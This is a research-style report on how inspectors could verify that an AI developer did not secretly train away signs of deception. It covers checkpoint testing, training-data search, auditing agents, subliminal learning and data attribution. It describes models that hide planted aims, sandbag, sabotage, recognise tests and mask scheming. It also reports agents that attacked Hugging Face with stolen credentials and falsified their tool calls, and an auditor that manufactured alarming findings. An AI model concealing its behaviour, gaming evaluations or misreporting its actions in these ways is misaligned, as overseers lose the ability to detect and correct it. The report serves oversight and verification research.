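Data-centre logs are the simplest place to start. An operator's scheduling software normally records which job used which chips and when, so even a ten-minute job would have its own entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this data stays with individual providers and excludes chips that a company runs on its own premises. If the developer is also the operator, its logs are just another declaration. Chips with built-in security features could sign the entries, which would make them much harder to falsify or omit, but such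 features have a mixed record. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions during 2024.

Network monitoring looks more promising, because it can detect the movement or use of a copy even when the training was tiny. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing a data centre's outside traffic and requiring the operator to show, on request, that its declared work accounts for that traffic. At two bytes per parameter, the weights in the example fill 2 terabytes, so sending a copy to another site would create a large transfer that the developer had to explain. If a substituted copy answered users, its answers would be part of the hashed traffic, and the developer would struggle to reproduce them with the deposited model. Inspectors would learn less about a copy that never leaves the building, and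 Cankaya and colleagues do not try to find undeclared data centres.

Power meters are useful mainly for detecting large runs. During training, chips alternate about once a second between intense calculation and exchanging results, and this rhythm is visible in the power a data centre draws. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of simulated data, with false alarms 1% of the time, when the operator made no attempt to hide the runs. The simulation included four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning runs as background, with or without a large run. Their method therefore can't reveal an undeclared fine-tuning run, because it treats fine-tuning as background.

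Measuring total electricity use doesn't solve this. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computing from power readings, but describes how tight that limit can be as an open question. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks for undeclared sites by accounting for the electricity on a national grid. But at the power per chip that Kimpson and colleagues assume, 7 chip-days use about 185 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in a week.

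Staff may know about training that instruments fail to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting them confidentially read some of their employer's declarations. An engineer who remembered fine-tuning a version of the model could then see that the run was missing. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, so that staff could report an omission without making unusual contact. Inspectors could offer rewards and anonymity, and in interviews they could ask everyone with access to the weights whether they knew of any version that was not in the record.

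A small run needs few people, which lowers the chance that someone will report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With five people, it would be about 5%. More than five might know in practice, since someone also had to run the deception test, see the 20% result and decide what to do about it.

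These numbers will fall as AI agents take over more of the engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of requiring these agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but notes that people could remove this behaviour. A further problem under a halt rule is that the agent doing the engineering might be the model suspected of deception.

Small runs need so little computing that inspectors may do better to track copies of the model than to account for chip time. Nobody can fine-tune the model without its weights. Harack and colleagues propose keeping all copies in a few secured locations, either cut off from outside networks or surrounded by a digital perimeter that records whatever crosses it. Inspectors could then concentrate their logs, network taps and interviews on those locations.

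Harack and colleagues also discuss models built to resist fine-tuning, which researchers have had some early success in making. The drawback for a halt rule is that a developer could not fine-tune such a model to repair it, and inspectors could not use fine-tuning to test it for hidden abilities.

Controlling the copies can't work once the developer has published a model's weights. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely. For other models, the controls have to be in place before the developer saves its first checkpoint. If inspectors secure the weights only after a dispute begins, the developer can't prove that it made no copies in the meantime.

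## Searching the record for training against the trigger

Even if every file in the deposit is genuine and no training is missing, inspectors still have to search a record that may contain millions of rollouts to work out what the developer did about the lying.

Apollo Research divides training-run assessments into three kinds, which may need different skills and different assessors. The table applies them to a halt rule.

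| Assessment | What inspectors need | What they do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Weights of intermediate checkpoints, with their raw chains of thought | Run the same tests on each checkpoint and compare the results | When trigger evidence appeared and when it faded | Why it faded, and anything no test detects at any stage |
| Data inspection | Training examples, environments, reward functions, and rollouts with scores | Search for test-like items and check which behaviour earned reward | Whether the developer trained on the sign, and whether lying paid | Pressure spread thinly over the whole run, and traits that leave no trace in the text |
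| Decision review | The decision log and the developer's own test results | Match each change to whatever prompted it | What the developer knew and how many remedies it tried | Reasons nobody wrote down |

### Testing the checkpoints

An assessor can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or test the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research prefers direct access because the assessor can then follow up on odd answers. Apollo would aim the tests mainly at power-seeking, the pursuit of long-term goals, and going along with training to serve some other goal. A rise and fall in more common faults, such as ignoring instructions, is weaker evidence that a capable schemer emerged.

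The deposit in the example contains full weights for every tenth checkpoint, so inspectors start with those 100. Testing each one in 500 situations takes 50,000 short conversations. Suppose the model lies about 20% of the time at every stored checkpoint from 600 to 700, and about 1% of the time from 710 onwards.

With 99 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints to compare, some will differ by chance. When the true rate stays at 20%, the difference between two tests of 500 situations has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the 99 comparisons below 5%, inspectors should ignore falls smaller than about 8 points. The fall of 19 points is well above that. But a fall of one point per stored checkpoint would be too small to detect between neighbours, so inspectors should also compare checkpoints that are 100 or 200 apart.

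Next they replay the ten segments between 700 and 710. They have to do this anyway to authenticate the record, and it also gives them approximate copies of checkpoints 701 to 709 to test. Suppose the rate falls to 16%, 11%, 7%, 4%, 2% and then 1%. This gradual decline over six checkpoints, about 14 hours of training, suggests that something was acting in every batch. A sudden drop within one segment would have suggested that a particular batch of data was responsible.

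Apollo Research has made one such comparison on a real model, testing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 against the released version with Anthropic's permission. The released version schemed half as often when the test gave it no goal or nudge towards one, but there was no significant change when the instructions strongly pushed a goal. An inspector who ran only one of these tests would have reported either a large improvement or none.

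### A test the developer has never seen

The developer in the example ran the trigger test at every tenth checkpoint. The situations were new each time, but the developer knew what kind to expect. Inspectors therefore need a second test that looks different, such as a long research task in which the model has to report its own failed experiments. They should run it on both checkpoint 700 and checkpoint 710 so they can compare the results. The table shows three invented outcomes.

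| Known test, 700 to 710 | New test, 700 to 710 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 1% | 24% to 2% | The model lies less in general, or conceals it better in general |
| 20% to 1% | 24% to 21% | The training affected only situations that resemble the known test |
| 20% to 1% | 2% to 2% | The new test could not detect the lying in the first place |

The first outcome would count in the developer's favor, but it would not rule out concealment. The second would be strong evidence of a narrow fix, whether or not the developer intended one.

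In 2025, Anthropic built a model with a hidden aim so that auditors could try to discover it. Researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, also called preference models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and to responses that recommend films. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and conceal that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) followed much the same procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and tested it after each stage.

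An automated interrogator held 100 conversations with the model from each stage. It readily got the model to reveal the secret after the first two stages but almost never after the last, even though the final model exploited the errors as much as before. An inspector questioning only the final checkpoint would have heard nothing suspicious, but could have learned the secret by questioning the previous one. This nearly demonstrates that old checkpoints can reveal what the final one conceals. However, the researchers planted the aim and taught the concealment in a separate stage. If concealment develops during ordinary training, there might be no checkpoint that has the aim but does not yet conceal it.

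Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two methods that the concealment training had not covered. They had the model write the user's next message and continue a passage about an assistant behaving strangely. Both methods revealed the aim in the earlier models but failed on the final one. Anthropic had more success with its original model, where the methods revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. So a model trained to resist one kind of questioning may resist others too. The final model still added chocolate to recipes, though. Where possible, the unseen test should measure what the model does, since admissions are easier to train away.

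### Inspecting the data and the decision log

Apollo Research suggests that developers begin by sharing a narrow slice of data, from between two close checkpoints that behave very differently. The ten segments in the example are such a slice. Inspectors could search them in four steps:

1. They look for the test itself, first by matching exact phrases and then by having a language model flag situations with the same structure. They find no copies, but the search does turn up the 2,000 written examples of candid reasoning.
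2. They compare the reward functions before and after checkpoint 700. The coding grader has changed, and no grader penalises suspicious reasoning.
3. They check whether lying paid. Suppose that before the repair, attempts in which the model falsely claimed its code worked scored 0.9 on average, and honest failures scored 0.3. After the repair, both score 0.3. This would be good evidence that the old grader rewarded lies and that the new one does not.
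4. They repeat the search on the segments from 690 to 700 and from 710 to 720. If those contain just as many honesty examples, the 2,000 are probably routine. If they contain none, the developer has more to explain.

METR wants similar access for people investigating AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it asks that investigators be able to run classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents happened during training.

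These searches work best when the cause is in one place. Apollo Research contrasts a single bad dataset or broken grader with a general pressure across hundreds of environments, which would be harder to fix. For example, a small penalty on long answers might lead a model to stop writing out its plans, even though nothing in the data mentioned deception. Apollo worries that developers have an incentive to conclude that a failure was local and easy to repair. The faulty grader in the example is one such convenient explanation, so inspectors should check whether lying was also rewarded in environments the developer never repaired.

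They then read the decision log for days 70 and 71 and find that the developer saw the 20% result, named the coding grader as the likely cause, and added the 2,000 examples to "improve honesty". The grader repair and the examples both entered the run right after checkpoint 700, so the dates don't show which change had which effect. The abandoned branches may be more informative. If they show that the developer first tried the repaired grader alone, saw the model still lie 12% of the time, and only then added the examples, the developer knew that the repair was not enough.

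Such a log also lets inspectors count the fixes the developer tried, though only those that staff chose to record. The count matters because repeated fixes can select for a model that passes the test while the underlying problem remains.

### What the auditing game supports

Anthropic's game is the best-known evidence that auditors benefit from seeing training data. Anthropic gave the model with the 52 reward-model errors to four teams, none of which knew its hidden aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to the training data detected the aim, while the fourth team, which lacked access, failed to.

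This result is weak evidence for depositing data. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the team without data a quarter of the time. A game with eight teams would be much more convincing if all four teams with data succeeded and all four without it failed, because the probability of that split by chance, given four failures, would be 1 in 70.

The fourth team also had no access to the weights and could only converse with the model, so the game can't show how much the data helped separately from the weights. The data were also unusually helpful because they included documents that described the reward-model errors in plain language. A team that searched for the right words could read about the behaviour it was looking for. A developer training against a halt trigger would have no reason to write such documents. The 2,000 examples of candid reasoning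 don't describe what the developer hoped they would do.

The game used only one model, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other hidden aims. It does show that people who don't know the answer beforehand can find a planted aim when they have data, weights and time. A fairer test for a halt rule would use many pairs of training records, each with one real repair and one cover-up. Teams would try to tell them apart with and without the data.

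### Automated search

A frontier training record is far too large for people to read, so inspectors would have to delegate most of the search to AI. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that solved Anthropic's auditing game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

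AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue.

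Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on how the models had been trained. Investigators identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs across all tools when models had learned it from documents and received the gentler of two kinds of training against confession. They succeeded in only 22.2% of runs with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been explicitly penalised for confessing. Anthropic's auditing game also used documents, so its model may have been one of the easier kind.

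More evidence did not always help. Investigators who were given summaries of tests that another program had run spent half of their sessions pursuing ideas from the summaries. They identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the summaries. Inspectors could have the same problem if they give an AI agent a list of suspicious items from the manifest, so they should start some agents without it.

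AuditBench's investigators had no access to training data, so it measures how well they can find a behaviour by examining the model. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the main results don't include a false-positive rate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models, some with a hidden behaviour and some without. Its score for audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed at 99.6. If that means it falsely flags 0.4% of harmless models, an inspector who audited all 1,000 checkpoints would still expect about four false alarms.

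Rosu and Wang at first rewarded the auditor for concerning findings, or for naming the planted behaviour, but it learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established. They solved this by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including harmless models in the training. An international body that built its own auditors would also be tempted to reward them for catching cheats.

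A more basic problem with searching transcripts is that false alarms can far outnumber real cases. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the best AI auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) when the researchers allowed them to flag 5% of innocent logs. Suppose the ten segments contain 1 million rollouts, and in 100 of them a grader penalized the model for mentioning deception. A search with an 80% catch rate and the same 5% false-positive rate would find 80 of those and wrongly flag about 50,000 others, so inspectors would have to read more than 600 flagged rollouts for each real case they found.

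The same search could measure a change in frequency much better. If the share of rollouts with deceptive reasoning fell from 20% to 1%, the auditor would flag about 20% of rollouts before the change and about 6% after it. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but unsuited to catching every case. For a halt rule, auditors are therefore better at locating the stretch of training where behaviour changed than at finding the few items that changed it. Hall and Thompson also found that two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs.

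People remain important at the last step. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, whereas the auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging and summarising thousands of them hid the evidence. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. All three acted openly, so a concealed saboteur would be harder to catch.

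METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the same difficulties in a real case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents do most of the reading. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, an error that would be especially harmful in a comparison of checkpoints.

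METR's analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR also could not rule out that the analysis agents were deliberately deceiving it, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Spot checks were hard because short excerpts made little sense without a lot of context.

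International inspectors could reduce some of these risks by using models from several developers and never relying only on the model under investigation or its close relatives. They could also plant 100 invented items in a copy of the record before each search. If the agents found 80, inspectors could estimate that the search misses about 20% of items like those they planted.

In the Hugging Face case, models had also falsified some of the evidence. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls in which an agent had substituted a different command for the one it appeared to run. These were small, obvious experiments, but they show that a developer could honestly deposit a rollout that falsely records what its model did.

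### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a perfect reader could miss some training against the trigger, because text can affect a model in ways its meaning does not reveal. Cloud and colleagues reported one such effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. When they train a second copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers, it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

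Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the case where both models start from the same weights and the teacher is then slightly altered. A small enough training step on any text the teacher generates moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student can pick up the teacher's preference for cats even from text about other subjects.

Meaning seems to matter little even in ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases written by a biased teacher. Students trained on them became 19.1 percentage points more likely to favour dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted the preference. In the same way, a model that conceals its intentions might pass on that tendency by writing 2,000 sincere-looking examples in praise of candour. Cloud and colleagues transmitted misalignment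 in some experiments, but most of the work concerns favourite animals.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended heavily on the instructions that preceded the question. In one test, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in its training and 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Nobody knows how strong the effect would be in a model with 1 trillion. If the effect depends on context, inspectors could miss the trait when they test a checkpoint under the wrong instructions.

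The effect is strongest between copies of the same model, which is the most likely arrangement inside one company. Among Tang and colleagues' small models, 97% of students trained on numbers from an identical model favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did. Their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher had different starting weights and saw its data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every untreated student, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

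A data manifest may contain none of the teacher's writing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences from teacher to student this way too, with less training than the number lists required. An inspector reading the manifest would find ordinary prompts and the student's answers.

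For this reason, the record should identify every model that wrote or scored training data, and the deposit should include those models' weights. Inspectors could then run the trigger test on the teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking where data came from, and testing the model that produced it, may work where content filters fail. But the teacher's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what it passes on. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher remained about as biased but passed on much less of that bias. Inspectors would therefore want the teacher's training data as well.

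In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher model write datasets for several unrelated tasks, train a fresh copy of the student model on each, and record how the weights change. The skills needed vary from task to task, but a trait the teacher puts into every dataset should appear in each set of weight changes to about the same degree.

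Suppose three datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1. But its variance is 10.7, and the trait's is only 0.0067. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.56 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait now dominates. The full method does this for all directions at once:

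û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S measures how much the changes vary between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. Inspectors can push the model further in that direction and watch what it does. When Egan and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, it began to mention its hidden favourite animal in unrelated answers.

The calculation always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find, so the result is a lead for inspectors to follow up. It also depends on the trait being unrelated to the tasks. That may not be true of the 2,000 examples, since a habit of writing innocent-looking reasoning could be part of the skill they teach. And because the examples form a single dataset, inspectors would need the model that wrote them so they could generate other datasets for comparison.

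## Tracing a change in behaviour to particular training

Inspectors may find the 2,000 examples of candid reasoning at the point in training where the rate of lying fell from 20% to 1%. Before they can fairly blame the developer, they have to establish three separate claims: that the rate fell after the developer added the examples, that the examples caused the fall, and that the developer added them for that purpose.

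| Claim | Evidence for it | What else could explain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sign disappeared after the training | The same tests on checkpoints from before and after, with dates from the deposit | A test that is too narrow, or that the model recognises |
| The training caused it | Reruns from the earlier checkpoint with and without the suspect data | Other changes made at the same time, or chance differences between reruns |
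| The developer intended it | Dated log entries, the developer's own test results and forecasts, abandoned branches | An honest repair with a side effect nobody expected |

Checkpoint tests settle the first claim in the example. Causation is harder, and researchers have three main ways to investigate it.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct method is to train the model again without the data and see what changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this as the ground-truth definition of influence but describes it as intractable in most practical settings because it means retraining from scratch. A deposit makes it much easier, because inspectors who hold checkpoint 700 and its optimizer state need to repeat only the ten disputed segments, which took one day of the 100-day run.

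Since the developer repaired the coding grader and added the 2,000 examples at the same time, inspectors need four versions of those segments:

1. They load checkpoint 700 and set up one branch with both changes, one with only the repaired grader, one with only the examples, and one with neither. Where they leave the examples out, they put in the same amount of ordinary text, so that every branch has the same number of updates.
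2. They let each branch write its own rollouts. The recorded rollouts came from a model that had already trained on some of the examples, so reusing them would bring back part of the influence the inspectors are trying to remove.
3. They repeat each branch with several random seeds and run the deception test on every result.

The table shows four invented outcomes, with the rate of lying at the end of each branch.

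| Neither change | Grader only | Examples only | Both | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 19% | 1% | The repaired grader caused the fall |
| 20% | 19% | 1% | 1% | The examples caused it |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% | Either change was enough |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | Something else in the segments caused it |

The third outcome is the reason to run all four branches. An inspector who removed only the examples would see the rate stay at 1% and wrongly conclude that they had no effect, and one who removed only the repair would make the same mistake about the grader.

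In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) describes a small test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a bonus for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus lowered the rate of this answer by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Retraining without an equal number of random rollouts did not change the rate. Inspectors need the random removal as a control to tell whether the particular data mattered or whether any change to the run would have had the same effect.

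Each branch also needs several reruns, because results can vary widely with the random seed. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs that differed only in their seeds gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Suppose reruns of the example vary less, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With three reruns per branch, the difference between two branches' averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/3), or about 4 points. That is precise enough to explain a fall of 19 points, but would leave a contribution of 5 points in doubt. The twelve reruns would take about 12% as much computing as the original run.

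*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, uses retraining to trace a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. OLMo 2 7B, an openly published model, refused certain harmful requests before its preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Afterwards it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Goodfire removed 30,000 suspect pairs out of 378,000 and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint, and the harmful answers fell by 63%. Twenty other models had written the answers in the data, and removing those from the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%.

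This is the closest published case to what inspectors of a halt rule would do, and it went fairly well. More than a third of the behaviour remained after 8% of the pairs were removed, which shows how widely a cause can be spread through ordinary data.

### Influence estimates

Inspectors can't retrain the model once for every item in the manifest. An influence estimate predicts what retraining would show, using a formula that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give as the root of most current methods:

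influence of d on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is a training item and q is an output to explain, such as an honest answer in a test situation. L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L(d) lists how much the loss on d would change if each weight changed slightly. Training on d moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss. If the gradients of d and q point in similar directions, the same movement also makes q more likely. H measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Dividing by H reduces the influence of sharply curved directions, where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

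In a model with only two weights, a training item might have the gradient (2, 5) and the honest answer (3, −1). Without the curvature matrix H, the influence is 2 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = 1. If the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, including H discounts the second weight and raises the influence to 6/1 − 5/10 = 5.5. For a model with a trillion weights, each gradient has a trillion entries, so any practical method has to approximate H and compress the gradients.

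To test such methods, Yu and colleagues taught invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter model, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. The success rate of a second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Decoy documents that copied the wording of the questions reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero.

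The methods did poorly partly because they averaged over whole documents, although only a few words in each carried the fact. The standard loss also gives almost no weight to words that the model already predicts with confidence, and these are often the words that matter. When Yu and colleagues changed the loss and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

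That is a large improvement, but tracing an invented fact with a one-word answer is easier than tracing a tendency to lie. The 2,000 examples resemble the harder setting, in which many documents teach the same thing in different words. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the data or changed its weight.

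Attribution is less explored for reinforcement learning, which *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls a critical gap in the research. Nautiyal's results there are discouraging. Several influence methods picked out the rollouts that had earned the bonus more than four times as often as chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, which ignored the planted behaviour, did about as well. Both approaches were detecting which training steps had changed the model at all. Among those steps, no method did noticeably better than chance.

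Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Corrected for text fluency, the scores were 0.49 in the first run, 0.62 in the second and 0.63 in the third. When Nautiyal generated fresh rollouts from the second run's checkpoint, the score dropped to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. An inspector using the same model and method could therefore have reported a cause or found none, depending on which set of rollouts they scored.

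The gradient of the planted word itself did point in the expected direction in all three runs, provided Nautiyal measured it where the word occurred in real answers. Scoring particular words may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts, although a habit such as concealment has no single word to score. Nautiyal had to use newly generated rollouts because the training logs contained only hashes of the originals, which is a good reason to deposit the full text.

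*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer could do this to argue that the 2,000 examples didn't cause the change in behaviour, or a rival state to argue that they did. The agreement should set the methods and controls before anyone opens the record.

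### Comparing internal activations

When a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a behaviour such as refusing a request. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues for using activations rather than weight gradients to trace bad behaviour, because the effect of one training example spreads thinly over a vast number of parameters.

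Goodfire used activations to choose which pairs to remove in the OLMo case:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before the preference training and answered afterwards.
2. They ran both answers to each request through the earlier model and averaged the activations over each answer. The later answer's activations minus the earlier answer's, averaged over all the requests, gave a direction for the change in behaviour.
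3. For every pair in the training data, they subtracted the activations of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one.
4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the behaviour's direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The top pairs scored nearly 0.6. In most of them, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused.

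Goodfire tested the ranking by removing the highest-ranked pairs and retraining. Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number ranked highest by a gradient method or a language model judge. The other two methods did better when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs. Once Goodfire had built the direction, scoring the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one H100 chip, compared with 128 hours for the gradient method.

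In the example, inspectors would start with test situations in which checkpoint 700 lies and checkpoint 710 does not. The 2,000 training examples don't come in pairs, so inspectors could compare each one with what checkpoint 700 would have written in its place. This would extend Goodfire's method, which Nautiyal describes as untested outside preference training.

A high similarity would suggest that the examples may have caused the change in behaviour, but the direction might represent telling the truth or only writing innocent-looking reasoning. Inspectors can test this by adding the direction to checkpoint 700's activations. If the model then makes fewer false statements, the direction is related to honesty. If it makes as many as before and only its reasoning looks more innocent, the examples probably taught concealment.

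Comparing the two checkpoints may also reveal side effects nobody thought to test for. A separate method from Goodfire exaggerates the difference between the models before and after training, so that a behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can be found with far fewer. Inspectors could use it to explore how checkpoint 710 might have behaved if the same training had continued.

### When the cause is spread over hundreds of environments

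All three methods work best when a small part of the data caused the change. Suppose instead that 300 reinforcement-learning environments contributed equally to the 19-point fall in the rate of lying. Removing one would raise the final rate by about 0.06 points, from 1% to 1.06%. Inspectors would need roughly 400,000 test situations for each of the two branches to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even then, variation between reruns would obscure the difference, and inspectors would still have 299 environments to test.

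The real effect of removing one environment might be even smaller, because the others teach the same lesson and can make up for it. Inspectors could remove 150 at once, but the model would also lose much of what it learned about its tasks, and a less capable model may lie less for reasons unrelated to honesty. A better experiment would keep all the environments and remove one suspected pressure, such as a penalty on long reasoning, from every grader. This works only if inspectors have already guessed which pressure matters.

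Influence estimates are weakened by the same kind of repetition that made TRAK fail with 50 documents per fact. Activation comparison ranks no environment clearly above the rest, because each environment's rollouts align only slightly with the direction of the change. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was spread so widely over a preference dataset that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data.

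The training that causes a change in behaviour may not resemble the change itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute has worked to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. An inspector who searched the training environments for deception or power-seeking would have found only programming exercises.

### Training that also teaches the model to recognise tests

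Even when it is certain which training caused a change in behaviour, it may be unclear what the change means. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, points out that training against scheming can have "two superficially identical outcomes": the model stops scheming, or it learns to hide its scheming better.

The study trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to cite and apply written rules against deceptive or covert actions. The training used a narrow set of environments where a model could gain by secretly breaking a rule. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training, covering behaviours such as sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. The training greatly reduced covert actions, but both models also mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation.

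| Model | Covert actions, before and after | Reasoning that mentions evaluation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% to 0.4% | 2.3% to 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% to 0.3% | 0.9% to 5.5% |

The increase in these mentions of being tested matters because they affect behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how researchers tested this by editing o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such passages from other transcripts.

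The rates in the table put a rough limit on how much of the improvement the extra mentions of the test could explain. If every additional mention turned a covert action into an honest one, they would account for 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-point improvement and 4.6 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point improvement. The rest could be real improvement, or it could come from the models recognising tests without writing that down. Hobbhahn raises the same doubt about evaluations in general, asking how far anyone can trust the other 80% of cases if a model mentions the test in 20%.

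The models learned to recognise tests without being taught to. At an early stage of the anti-scheming training, the researchers removed transcripts that mentioned evaluation from the data, but such mentions still increased. In a separate experimental run that trained only capabilities, they rose about tenfold, to 20.6%. So the deception score in the example could fall because ordinary training had made the model better at spotting tests.

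The study also tested whether anti-scheming training would remove a planted misaligned goal. The researchers first taught o4-mini to sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The model mostly stopped, but further adversarial testing found cases in which it broke the rules to pursue the goal. It had not been taught to resist the training, so a model that acted to preserve its goal might do so more successfully.

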